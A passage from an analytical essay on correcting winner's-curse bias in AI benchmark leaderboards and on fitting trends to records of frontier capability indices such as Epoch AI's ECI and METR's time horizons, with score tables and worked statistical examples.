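| o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 145.34–148.51 | No |
| o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 | 145.97–151.30 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 | None, because it fixes the scale | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 | 148.88–152.47 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 | 151.28–155.05 | No |
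| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 | 153.04–157.24 | Yes, just |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 | 153.70–159.65 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 | 156.10–161.24 | Yes, just |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 | 158.95–164.88 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 159.33–165.76 | Yes |

For seven of the 12 records with an interval, the previous record's score falls inside that interval. Three of these are borderline, because the previous score is inside by about a tenth of a point or less. Chance could easily produce the leads of the other four (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Fable 5). Claude Fable 5's interval is more than eight times as wide as its lead.

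This is only a rough test. It ignores the uncertainty in the previous record's score, which makes leads look more secure than they are. It also ignores errors that the two models share, which makes leads look less secure than they are. o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are each the Pro version of the model whose record they broke, so a small real gain is plausible even though we can't confirm it from the scores.

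The doubtful records contribute little to the overall rise. The running maximum rose from 130.00 to 162.48 over these 13 steps. The four weakest leads account for 2.7 of those 32.5 points, and the two largest for 12.7.

The formula for equal models also gives a rough estimate of the bias at the end of the series. By late July 2026, four models were within 1.5 points of each other: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their intervals imply standard errors of about 1.8 points. If the four are equally able and their errors are independent, the top score is about 1.9 points too high on average, since c₄ is 1.03. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.3 points too high. The true correlation is unknown but could be higher than 0.5, because all four scores depend heavily on the same few hard benchmarks.

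Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an overstatement of 1.3 to 1.9 points makes the frontier appear to cross a threshold about five to seven weeks too early. It also makes the slope slightly too steep if the slope starts from a model with a clear lead. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was six points ahead of every earlier model, so the overstatement was close to zero. If the overstatement then grew to between 1.3 and 1.9 points by July 2026, it would add roughly one point a year to the apparent rate of progress.

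## How can the overstatement be corrected?

A correction can estimate either the leader's true level or the true frontier. In the earlier example with two models truly three points apart, subtracting the average overstatement in the leader's score, 0.7 points, would leave the frontier estimate 0.4 points too low. Most published methods estimate the leader's level, so a forecaster who uses them for the frontier should expect some overcorrection.

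### Testing the leader again

The simplest remedy is to choose the leader with one set of questions and score it with another. If there are no new questions, a tester can split the old ones in half at random, as Xu and colleagues did. Luck on the first half does not carry over to the second, so the new score is right on average for that model.

Choosing the leading model on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half makes the result less precise. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3.0 points on 99 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, compared with 2.1 on all of them. Using fewer questions also makes it more likely that the wrong model is chosen. If one of two models is truly three points better, the weaker one scores higher about 24% of the time on half of the questions and 16% on all of them. With the split, the average reported score is then 0.7 points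 below the true frontier, while the ordinary maximum is only 0.3 points too high.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) reports a similar loss in simulations of a job-training trial with 13 sites. Choosing the best site using only half of the data lowered the true benefit at the chosen site by more than a quarter.

Testing the leader on new questions avoids this problem, because the tester can use the whole original benchmark to choose the leader. The tester can then report only the new score, or combine the two scores with a formula that accounts for the selection, as *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) does. Retesting the top five models and reporting the highest new score would bring back the winner's curse.

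Repeated splits can also estimate the bias without discarding half of the questions. Xu and colleagues average the winner's drop from one half to the other over 200 splits. They multiply this average by √½, because the full benchmark is twice as long as each half, and subtract the result from the winner's score on the full benchmark. In 100 simulated benchmarks, this correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.06. The typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.64, because the correction doesn't remove ordinary chance error.

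Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply repeated splits to prompt search. A developer who tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best score has probably picked a lucky prompt. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts. It splits a separate set of questions in half ten times, each time using one half to set a weight for each prompt and the other half to score the prompts. It then averages the weighted scores over all ten splits.

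A test of SIREN used eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average estimate was within 0.2 points of the reference value. But the reference value uses SIREN's weighting rule, so part of the difference comes from the rule and not from luck.

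The weights are also nearly equal at the setting used in these tests. Two prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. The same setting would estimate the average model on a list of AI models instead of the best one. A sharper setting puts more weight on the leader, but intervals become less reliable as the rule gets closer to picking a single winner. In a simulation with near ties, intervals based on a single winner contained the true value 89.8% of the time, while those based on smooth weights did so at least 93.7% of the time.

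### What a bootstrap can and can't do

A bootstrap simulates a new test by drawing questions at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and scoring every model on the drawn questions. Averaging the highest scores from several thousand draws makes the overstatement worse when the models are equally able. The original scores already contain chance error, and each draw adds more of about the same size, so the combined standard deviation is √2 times as large. For the ten equal models in the GPQA example, the average overstatement rises from 3.3 points to 4.6.

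The tester can instead use the same draws to estimate the bias. For each draw, the tester calculates how far the winner's score in that draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark, then subtracts the average excess from the top score. For equally able models with independent errors, this removes about 71% of the bias. Some bias remains because chance has spread the original scores further apart than the models' true levels, so the models look less closely matched in the draws than they are. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction removed 68% of the bias.

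Their preferred version draws fewer questions, for instance 268 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Smaller draws are noisier, which makes the accidental gaps between models matter less. They then multiply the average excess by √(268/500) to rescale it to the full benchmark. This version removed 85% of the bias in the simulations. On the 14 real benchmarks, it reduced the average difference between the halves from 2.38 points to 0.73.

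Smaller draws also blur real gaps. When two models are truly ten points apart on 500 tasks, the winner's average overstatement is less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracts 0.18. The size of the draw affects the answer too. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the correction is 1.12 points with 268 tasks per draw and 1.91 with 12. (The 0.90 points in the previous section is an average over the two tied places.)

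### Shrinkage and the Bayesian maximum

Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average of a group of similar models:

corrected score = group mean + w × (score − group mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the score and τ is the standard deviation of the models' true levels. If the group mean is 90, the leader scores 94, τ is 2 and σ is 2.1, then w is 4 / (4 + 4.41), or 0.476, and the corrected score is 90 + 0.476 × 4 = 91.9. The correction attributes a little over half of the leader's advantage to luck.

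τ can be estimated from the scores. If their standard deviation is 2.9 points, their variance is 8.41. Subtracting the 4.41 due to chance error leaves 4, and the square root of that gives an estimate for τ of 2 points. The estimate is rough when there are only a handful of models.

Shrinkage can also change which model leads, because it adjusts precise scores less than noisy ones. If another model scores 93.5 with a standard error of only 1 point, its corrected score is 92.8, which is higher than the leader's 91.9.

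Shrinkage lowers the score of a real breakthrough as well as a lucky score, which is the main danger for a running maximum. A model whose true level is 94 would get a corrected score of 91.9 on average, about two points too low. New models are usually better than old ones, so shrinking their scores towards the average of everything released so far would make the series systematically too low. The average should instead cover models from about the same time that were plausible contenders before anyone saw their scores.

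Shrinking the leader's score still doesn't give the frontier, because the runner-up's true level may be higher. A full Bayesian calculation accounts for this by drawing plausible true levels for all the models together, taking the highest in each draw, and averaging these maximums. The next table shows the result for a leader at 94 and a runner-up at 93, both with a standard error of 2.1 and a group mean of 90.

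| Assumed spread of true levels (τ) | Leader's corrected score | Average of the higher level in each draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| 2 points | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| 4 points | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| No limit (flat prior) | 94.0 | 94.8 |

The prior therefore moves the estimated frontier by more than three points. With a flat prior, the estimate is higher than the top score, for the same reason as in the bootstrap. Epoch AI's Bayesian ECI has a flat prior on capability, so taking the highest value in each of its draws would add to the overstatement.

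Joint draws have the advantage that a running maximum computed within each draw can't fall over time, because each model has one true level per draw. If the top score is instead corrected separately at each date, the series can fall even though no capability has been lost, because the arrival of a close rival increases the estimated bias.

Estimating the prior from the data, an approach known as empirical Bayes, can be unreliable. Andrews and colleagues tested it on estimates of economic opportunity in US neighbourhoods, assuming that true levels followed a bell curve. The resulting intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the urban area. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the winner's bias. The prior was fitted to all 173 entries, strong and weak, which probably made the spread of true levels look so wide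 that the correction barely changed the leaders' scores.

### Reporting a set of possible leaders

When scores are too close to identify a single leader, the report can list the models that might be best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* uses a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which removes a model from the list only if some other model beats it by more than chance would explain. The required gap grows with the number of models, because large gaps are more likely to arise by chance when there are more comparisons.

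Suppose ten models answer GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.5. A list that contains the best model at least 95% of the time must then include every model within about five points of the leader. A model that scores 90 when the leader scores 94 therefore stays on the list. On the paper's six leaderboard tasks, the 95% lists contain between 8 and 35 models.

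The method needs each model's result on each question, so that the errors the models share cancel out.

Xu and colleagues group models by the ranks they reach in the bootstrap draws. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading group contains 13 of the 173 entries. The two tied leaders come first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. The benchmark's tasks come from 12 software projects. If all tasks from one project are assumed to be capable of being unusually easy or hard together, the leading group shrinks to 4 entries, but the estimated bias rises only from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

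On a running-maximum chart, such a list can show which records are firm. If the previous record holder is still on the list when a new model takes first place, the chart can mark the step as uncertain, but the list doesn't correct the step's height.

### Estimating the winner's true level

*Inference on Winners* bases its corrections on the fact that the leader came first. The leader's score must therefore be above the runner-up's, so its possible scores follow a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The conditional estimate is the true level that would make the leader's observed score the median of this cut-off curve. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

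For a leader at 94 with a standard error of 2.1 and independent errors, the estimate depends strongly on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Estimate of the leader's true level |
|---|---|
| 90.0 | 93.9 |
| 93.0 | 91.6 |
| 93.8 | 78.9 |

A clear lead needs almost no correction, but a very narrow one produces an unusable estimate. A much weaker model would rarely win, but when it did, it would typically score just above the cut-off, so the method can't rule out very low levels when the lead is narrow.

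Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first sets a range around the top score that is wide enough to allow for the largest error among all the models. This range contains the winner's true level at least 99.5% of the time. The method then restricts the conditional calculation to that range. With ten models, the range is 94 plus or minus 7.3 points, so the estimate can't fall below 86.7.

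In the neighbourhood data, the average width of a 95% interval was 1.13 percentile points of income with the usual method, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method. In the job-training trial, one site was so far ahead of the others that the conditional and hybrid estimates were within $3 of its original result of over $6,500.

Statisticians disagree about which guarantee to aim for. Conditional intervals are reliable for each possible winner considered separately, while hybrid intervals are reliable on average over whichever option wins. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) favours the conditional guarantee because people want accurate results for the option they chose, but concedes that this guarantee can be so strict that almost nothing can be established. The average guarantee is enough for a series with many record holders, while a claim about one named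 model gives more reason to use the conditional guarantee.

### Margins, top-few averages and quantiles

A simpler correction is to ignore small improvements. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed such a rule for machine-learning competitions, where contestants can submit many times and use the published scores to tune their entries to the hidden answers. A new score replaces the best one only if it is higher by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, so contestants learn nothing from small chance differences.

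Under this rule, the largest possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. With the usual leaderboard on Kaggle, a competition site, it can grow with the square root of that number. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly. The protection weakens if one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that submits many hidden versions of a model poses a similar problem.

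Requiring a new score to beat the running maximum by a margin prevents some false records but also misses some real ones. Suppose the current record of 90 is exactly right, and a new model has a true level of 92, measured with a standard error of 2.1. The true frontier is now 92, but the series stays at 90 if the model's measured score doesn't clear the margin.

| Rule | Chance that the new model sets a record | Its average score when it does | Average level of the series |
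|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score counts | 83% | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| It must win by more than 3 points | 32% | 94.4 | 91.4 |

With the margin, the series misses the advance about two-thirds of the time. When the model enters the series, its score is 2.4 points too high on average, because only a lucky result could exceed the previous record by the margin. A margin is therefore better for labeling uncertain records than for filtering the series.

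Averaging the top few scores reduces the influence of any one lucky result. For the ten equal models in the GPQA example, the mean of the top three is 2.3 points too high on average, compared with 3.3 for the maximum. But averaging understates the frontier when one model is truly ahead. If the best model's true score is 95 and the next two are at 90, the mean is 91.7 even with perfect measurements. Using the second-highest score has the same weakness. On the ECI, a second-highest series would not have reached o1's level until Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived more than three months later, a serious delay for a series meant to show when a capability first exists.

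A high quantile, such as the score that 10% of models exceed, also depends on how many weak models are in the data. If ten weak models are added to a list of ten, two models can exceed the quantile instead of one, so it falls even though the frontier hasn't moved. These alternatives also still need a correction. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (2024) proposes a separate two-step method for cases where researchers select several leaders or everything above a quantile, because existing methods either don't apply or are too cautious.

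### Which correction to use

Analysts who have results for every model on every question should estimate the bias with the smaller-draw bootstrap and check it against repeated half-splits. The calculation for each date should include only models released by then, since later models could not have competed for that record. If one model leads clearly in nearly all draws, its score is better left uncorrected, because the method tends to subtract too much. Testing the leader on new questions is worthwhile when a decision depends on whether it has passed a threshold.

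If only scores and standard errors are available, joint Bayesian draws are the best way to estimate the frontier. The forecaster should choose the comparison group before looking at the leader's score and show the results for several values of τ. Correlations between the models' errors are usually unknown, so it also helps to run the estimate with correlations of 0 and 0.5. The hybrid interval is more suitable for estimating the true level of one named record holder.

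When a hub publishes only scores, a forecaster can still estimate the standard error approximately from the number of questions. Multiplying it by c_k, where k is the number of close contenders, gives the average bias in the worst case, where the models are equally able and their errors are independent. For five contenders in the GPQA example, the forecaster should then report the corrected level as a range from the top score down to 2.5 points below it. If a threshold lies within that range, the forecaster can't yet say that the frontier has crossed it.

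## How should a trend be fitted to a series of records?

The usual method is least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the records. Epoch AI has fitted the ECI frontier in several ways, and its estimates of progress since 2024 agree well, at 14 to 15.5 points a year. Its estimates for earlier years are 6 and 8 points a year, so the size of the speed-up is much less certain than the current pace.

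### Four ways to prepare the data

Before fitting anything, an analyst has to decide what counts as a data point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries four answers:

| Preparation | Data points | What gets the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Periods with many records |
| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record | Periods when these companies released often |
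| Daily maximum | The running maximum on every day | Records that stood for a long time |
| Daily interpolated | A value for every day, on a straight line from each record to the next | Long gaps between records, but without the flat steps |

A trend fitted only to records gives GPT-5 Pro as much weight as o1, although GPT-5 Pro raised the ECI record by 0.29 points and o1 raised it by 6. Fitting to named releases avoids much of the winner's curse, because a model's score doesn't affect whether it is included. But many of those models were below the frontier when they came out, and the rule would miss a record set by any other company.

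The daily maximum is sensitive to how often developers release models. Suppose the best system inside the laboratories improves steadily by 12 points a year. If developers release once a year, the best available model is on average 6 points behind that system. If they switch to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point, so the daily maximum gains an extra 5.5 points even though research has not sped up. Interpolating between records removes most of this effect, but the value for any day can't be calculated until the next record appears.

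Applying three of these methods to the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 gives similar slopes:

| Preparation | Points per year | Level of the line on 26 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 14.2 | 149.6 |
| Daily maximum | 14.7 | 148.5 |
| Daily interpolated | 13.9 | 149.7 |

Epoch AI also found that its main conclusions held under all four preparations. The daily methods turn 13 records into more than 600 data points, so error bars calculated as if those points were independent will be far too narrow.

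### What people can use between records

A trend line fitted to the records is usually above the score of the best available model. On 13 November 2025, the line that Epoch AI later fitted was at 153.88. The best released model, GPT-5 Pro, had scored 150.29, a level the line had reached three months earlier. Five days later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.06, which closed most of the gap.

The fitted line estimates how strong a new record will be if one arrives on a given day. Someone who wants to know when a capability will be available needs the running maximum instead, and the two can give dates that are weeks apart. The line reached 152 in late September 2025, but the first model to reach it, Gemini 3 Pro, came almost eight weeks later. Occasionally the running maximum is ahead, as when o1 passed 142 about three and a half weeks before the line did.

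The gaps between the 13 records range from 16 to 104 days and average 53. On a randomly chosen day in that period, the next record was on average 32 days away. A simple correction is therefore to add about a month to the date when the line crosses a threshold. A better one is to simulate many future series of records, drawing the gaps from past gaps and the scores from the range around the line, and to note when each series first passes the threshold.

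### From one break to two separate trends

For its first fit, Epoch AI used the 17 records from its analysis of 149 models. It fitted two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint:

score = c + b₁ × min(t − k, 0) + b₂ × max(t − k, 0)

Here t is the release date, k is the breakpoint, c is the level at the breakpoint, and b₁ and b₂ are the slopes before and after it. Fitting both segments at each of 5,000 candidate dates for k gave the smallest squared error at 8 April 2024.

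| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters and for which lower scores are better. The two-segment model had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the single line, and a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the two-segment model had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

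Only six of the 17 records predate the break, and they are very unevenly spaced. The record rose by 14.6 points in the 14 weeks from Gopher to GPT-3.5, then by less than one point in the year after GPT-4. The slope of 8.3 averages these fast and slow periods. Epoch AI advises caution with its scores from before 2023, although its conclusions don't change substantially without them. The misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro entry also sets a record in this dataset, four points above GPT-4o in May 2024, and may have moved the estimated break earlier.

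In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves instead of two. In this table, t is years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a change of pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break that the software selects | At most one change of pace |
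| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Growth by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at date t₀ |

The test, called expanding-window validation, imitates real forecasting. For the ECI, it begins with data up to June 2024, fits each curve and measures the errors on later models. It then adds an observation and repeats the process. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether another curve would perform best when it dropped each observation in turn or, for the daily series, blocks of 10% of the data.

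Epoch AI applied this to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. Progress accelerated on the first three, and the reasoning split predicted best across them. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves came close to the best results, so the test couldn't determine the exact form of growth. The choice of curve hardly affects a six-month forecast but greatly affects a five-year one, since one of the candidates reaches infinity.

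A single line fitted WeirdML V2 best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results. Progress may have been slower in other fields.

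The September 2026 fit splits the records only by whether the model is a reasoning model. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except seven, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. It then fits one line to the 13 reasoning records and another to 10 non-reasoning records, starting with GPT-4. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rises 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, equal to almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

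The 6-point line shows how models without reasoning progressed, not the trend in the overall running maximum. Its last five models, from Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to GPT-4.5, never held the overall record because a reasoning model was already ahead. The overall record rose even more slowly between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gaining 3.8 points in 15 months.

### How Epoch AI builds its prediction interval

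The September chart has a band around each line, within which the next record should fall 90% of the time if the trend continues. Epoch AI builds it in four steps:

1. Take the 500 resampled versions of the ECI that also give each model its 90% interval. Each version has its own scores and therefore its own list of records.
2. Fit a line to each list and calculate how widely the records scatter around it.
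3. For the date of interest, place a Student-t distribution around each line. This resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails when there are few data points.
4. Average the 500 distributions and find the 5th and 95th percentiles.

In symbols, the probability that a record at date t scores no more than y is

F(y | t) = (1/D) × Σ F_ν( (y − a_d − b_d t) / s_d )

where D is the number of resampled versions, a_d and b_d are the intercept and slope in version d, s_d is the scatter around that line, and F_ν is the Student-t distribution with the matching degrees of freedom.

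The interval is probably too narrow for dates well beyond the data. A line fitted to 13 points could be slightly too steep or too shallow, and the resulting error grows with distance from the data. The standard textbook formula widens each line's scatter to allow for this, while Epoch AI's formula leaves the scatter unchanged. With these 13 dates, the textbook formula would make the scatter 17% larger by 3 September 2026 and 26% larger by the end of the year. The interval may also be somewhat too high, because picking records from resampled scores adds to the winner's curse.

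Even so, the band is too wide to reveal a slowdown quickly. The last record in the fit is Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 on 9 June 2026. The lower edge of the band doesn't pass that score until 17 September. So for 100 days, a new record just above Fable 5's score would have fallen within the band, even if progress had almost stopped.

### METR's doubling times

METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. A constant slope then means that horizons double at regular intervals, and the doubling time is

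doubling time = ln 2 / slope

Like Epoch AI, METR has by default fitted trends only to models that set a record on release. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of its measurements, the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. The last column of the table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719 minutes, to 160 hours, or four working weeks.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 719 minutes to 160 hours |
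|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 24 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

The faster recent doubling is consistent with an acceleration, and Epoch AI's fit to METR's data found that progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. But the three estimates aren't independent, because all of them include the latest models. The estimate for the shortest period is also the most sensitive to errors in those models' horizons, which are the least precise. In the data Epoch AI used, the range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, a span of about three and a half doublings, or ten months of progress at the fastest rate.

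In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if it affected only the end of a two-year trend, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days. The choice of starting year changes the doubling time far more. Extensions of the trend will also be harder to check, because METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

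### How much can 13 records show?

A close fit to a line is weak evidence for a trend in records, because a series of records can only rise. The September line explains about 98% of the variation in the 13 scores. Replacing the scores with the numbers 1 to 13 gives an equally good fit, so most of the apparent regularity comes from the fairly even timing of the records.

Each record also depends on those before it, because an inflated score keeps later genuine improvements out of the series. Some of the points that would have fallen below the trend line are therefore missing, which makes progress look smoother than it was.

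A good check is to remove one record at a time and fit the line again. For the reasoning models, the slope stays between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year whichever record is left out. The non-reasoning slope is much less stable. Without GPT-4, it rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the speed-up falls from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. GPT-4 has a large effect because it came out almost a year before the next record, so it determines the left end of the line nearly alone.

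That doesn't justify leaving GPT-4 out, because its long lead is evidence that progress was slow in 2023, although its score is uncertain by several points. The check does show that the comparison depends on one year of slow progress. It also suggests that progress was already speeding up in early 2024, before o1-mini, which agrees with the April break in the first fit. The 90% interval for that break ends more than three weeks before o1-mini's release.

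When the breakpoint is chosen after seeing the data, the usual AIC and BIC penalties make a break look better supported than it is. They treat its date as a single extra parameter, but a search over 5,000 dates has many chances to find an accidental bend. The reasoning split avoids the search by using a known property of each model, but it still relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI proposed it after the faster progress had become visible. Expanding-window validation has the same weakness, because the later data helped to determine which curves were candidates.

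Uneven release pace affects the records-only fit too. Five of the 13 records fall in the first half of the period and eight in the second, so the later months have more influence on the line. Its slope differs little from that of the interpolated fit, which suggests that the imbalance had little effect here. The effect could be much larger if one company began releasing an upgrade every few weeks.

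### Could the 2024 acceleration come from the measurements?

Epoch AI treats a change in the ECI's slope as a sign that progress has become faster or slower. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the ECI and METR's time horizons may have started rising faster in 2024 because both began to rely on a different kind of test. In that case, they don't confirm each other.

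For the ECI, the argument is that many new benchmarks appeared around the same time as reasoning models. Most cover mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which suit those models. If the index increasingly measures what new models are best at, their scores rise faster than their general ability. The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Those released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme estimates.

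METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are short software actions, and most of the rest are longer programming tasks. A long task usually requires many steps to go right in a row, which magnifies small improvements. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 54%. Steady improvement per step would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and their scores depended on the long ones. According to the essay, the bend in METR's series comes at about that point, with roughly 25% of all tasks solved.

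Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. This odd result supports the idea that the two groups of tasks behave differently. A single curve has to fit both groups, and perfect results on the short tasks make it steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

Other evidence is less clear. Scores on WeirdML V2 didn't accelerate. The essay's explanation would predict this for a single benchmark with a shallow slope, but so would Epoch AI's explanation about training. In the essay's reading, the mathematics index bends less than the ECI, which could reflect a smaller change in the index's benchmarks, though by the essay's own account this may be wishful.

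The ECI is also partly protected against this problem because its formula estimates a slope for every benchmark, so a steeper test doesn't by itself make measured progress faster. The artefact requires something more, such as benchmarks whose curves differ in shape or a shift in the skills tested. According to the essay itself, a different curve would leave the broad pattern of scores much the same, and its own evidence is "far from conclusive".

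The best test would be to refit the index using only benchmarks that cover both periods and see whether the bend remains. Few benchmarks have a wide enough range, which Epoch AI names as the main limitation of its analysis. Until someone runs this test, there is good evidence that mathematics and programming scores have risen faster, but not that the pace of general progress has doubled. Someone forecasting the ECI itself can use the recent slope whatever the test would show, as long as the mix of benchmarks doesn't change greatly again.

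### Fitting a high quantile to all models

Quantile regression avoids basing the trend on record holders alone. An ordinary fit aims for the average score, while a 0.98-quantile fit looks for a curve with 98% of the models below it. To find that curve, the computer minimises the pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other:

loss = 0.98 × u if u is positive, and 0.02 × (−u) if u is negative

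where u is the actual score minus the predicted one. A model one point above the curve costs 49 times as much as a model one point below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. A single extreme score has limited influence, because the loss grows in proportion to the distance and not to its square.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this method on thousands of open-weight models and six benchmarks. They chose it over the maximum because they found outliers in every model family. Their curves relate scores to the computing used in a model's initial training, not to its release date. The curves are S-shaped, so they flatten as scores approach a ceiling.

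They divided the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and tested them on the next. If a curve still holds, about 98% of the new models should score below it. The actual share stayed within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the curve in the earliest test, so the frontier had risen even for models with the same training compute. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

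The share of new models below the S-curves differed from the target by an average of 2.2 percentage points across all six benchmarks. A flat line that ignores computing power had an average error of 3.6 points. A more flexible curve fitted the original data about as well as the S-curve but did slightly worse on new models, with an average error of 2.4 points.

A forecaster could use release dates instead of computing power, but the ECI has only 264 models. Only about five would be above a 0.98-quantile curve, so the result would still depend on a few scores. A lower quantile would be more stable but further below the frontier. By design, the method also ignores some of the best models, which matter most for forecasting when a dangerous capability will first appear. It is more useful for checking whether a trend has changed, which it has if far more than 2% of new models score above an old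 curve.

### How the forecasts performed

The first fit used records only through December 2025, so later records can test it. The table shows two lines extended to the dates of the five records after GPT-5.2 Pro: the two-segment line from that fit and a single straight line fitted to the same 17 records. The scores up to Claude Fable 5 come from the September 2026 version of the index.

| Record | Release date in 2026 | Two segments | Single line | Actual score |
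|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 157.7 | 153.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.9 | 154.0 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 160.9 | 155.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.9 | 156.9 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166.6 | 159.5 | 166 to 167 |

The two-segment line stayed within 1.5 points of the new scores, even for a model released almost nine months after the data ended. The single line was 3 points too low in February and about 7 too low in September. This comparison is better evidence for the acceleration on the index than AIC or BIC, because nobody could have used the new scores to choose the breakpoint. It can't settle the dispute about the measurements, since the new scores come from much the same kinds of benchmark.

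Revisions to the index are about as large as the forecast errors. The two-segment line was 1.9 points above the June score that ProPakistani reported for Claude Fable 5 (161) and 0.9 points above the one it reported for GPT-5.5 Pro (160). Anyone testing a forecast should therefore decide in advance which version of the scores to use.

The September line also did well on its first test. It gave 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored about a point above that. In the previous three months, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's record, and by the day before Astra's release the line was 2.8 points above the best score. A forecaster who watched only the staircase could easily have mistaken this for a slowdown.

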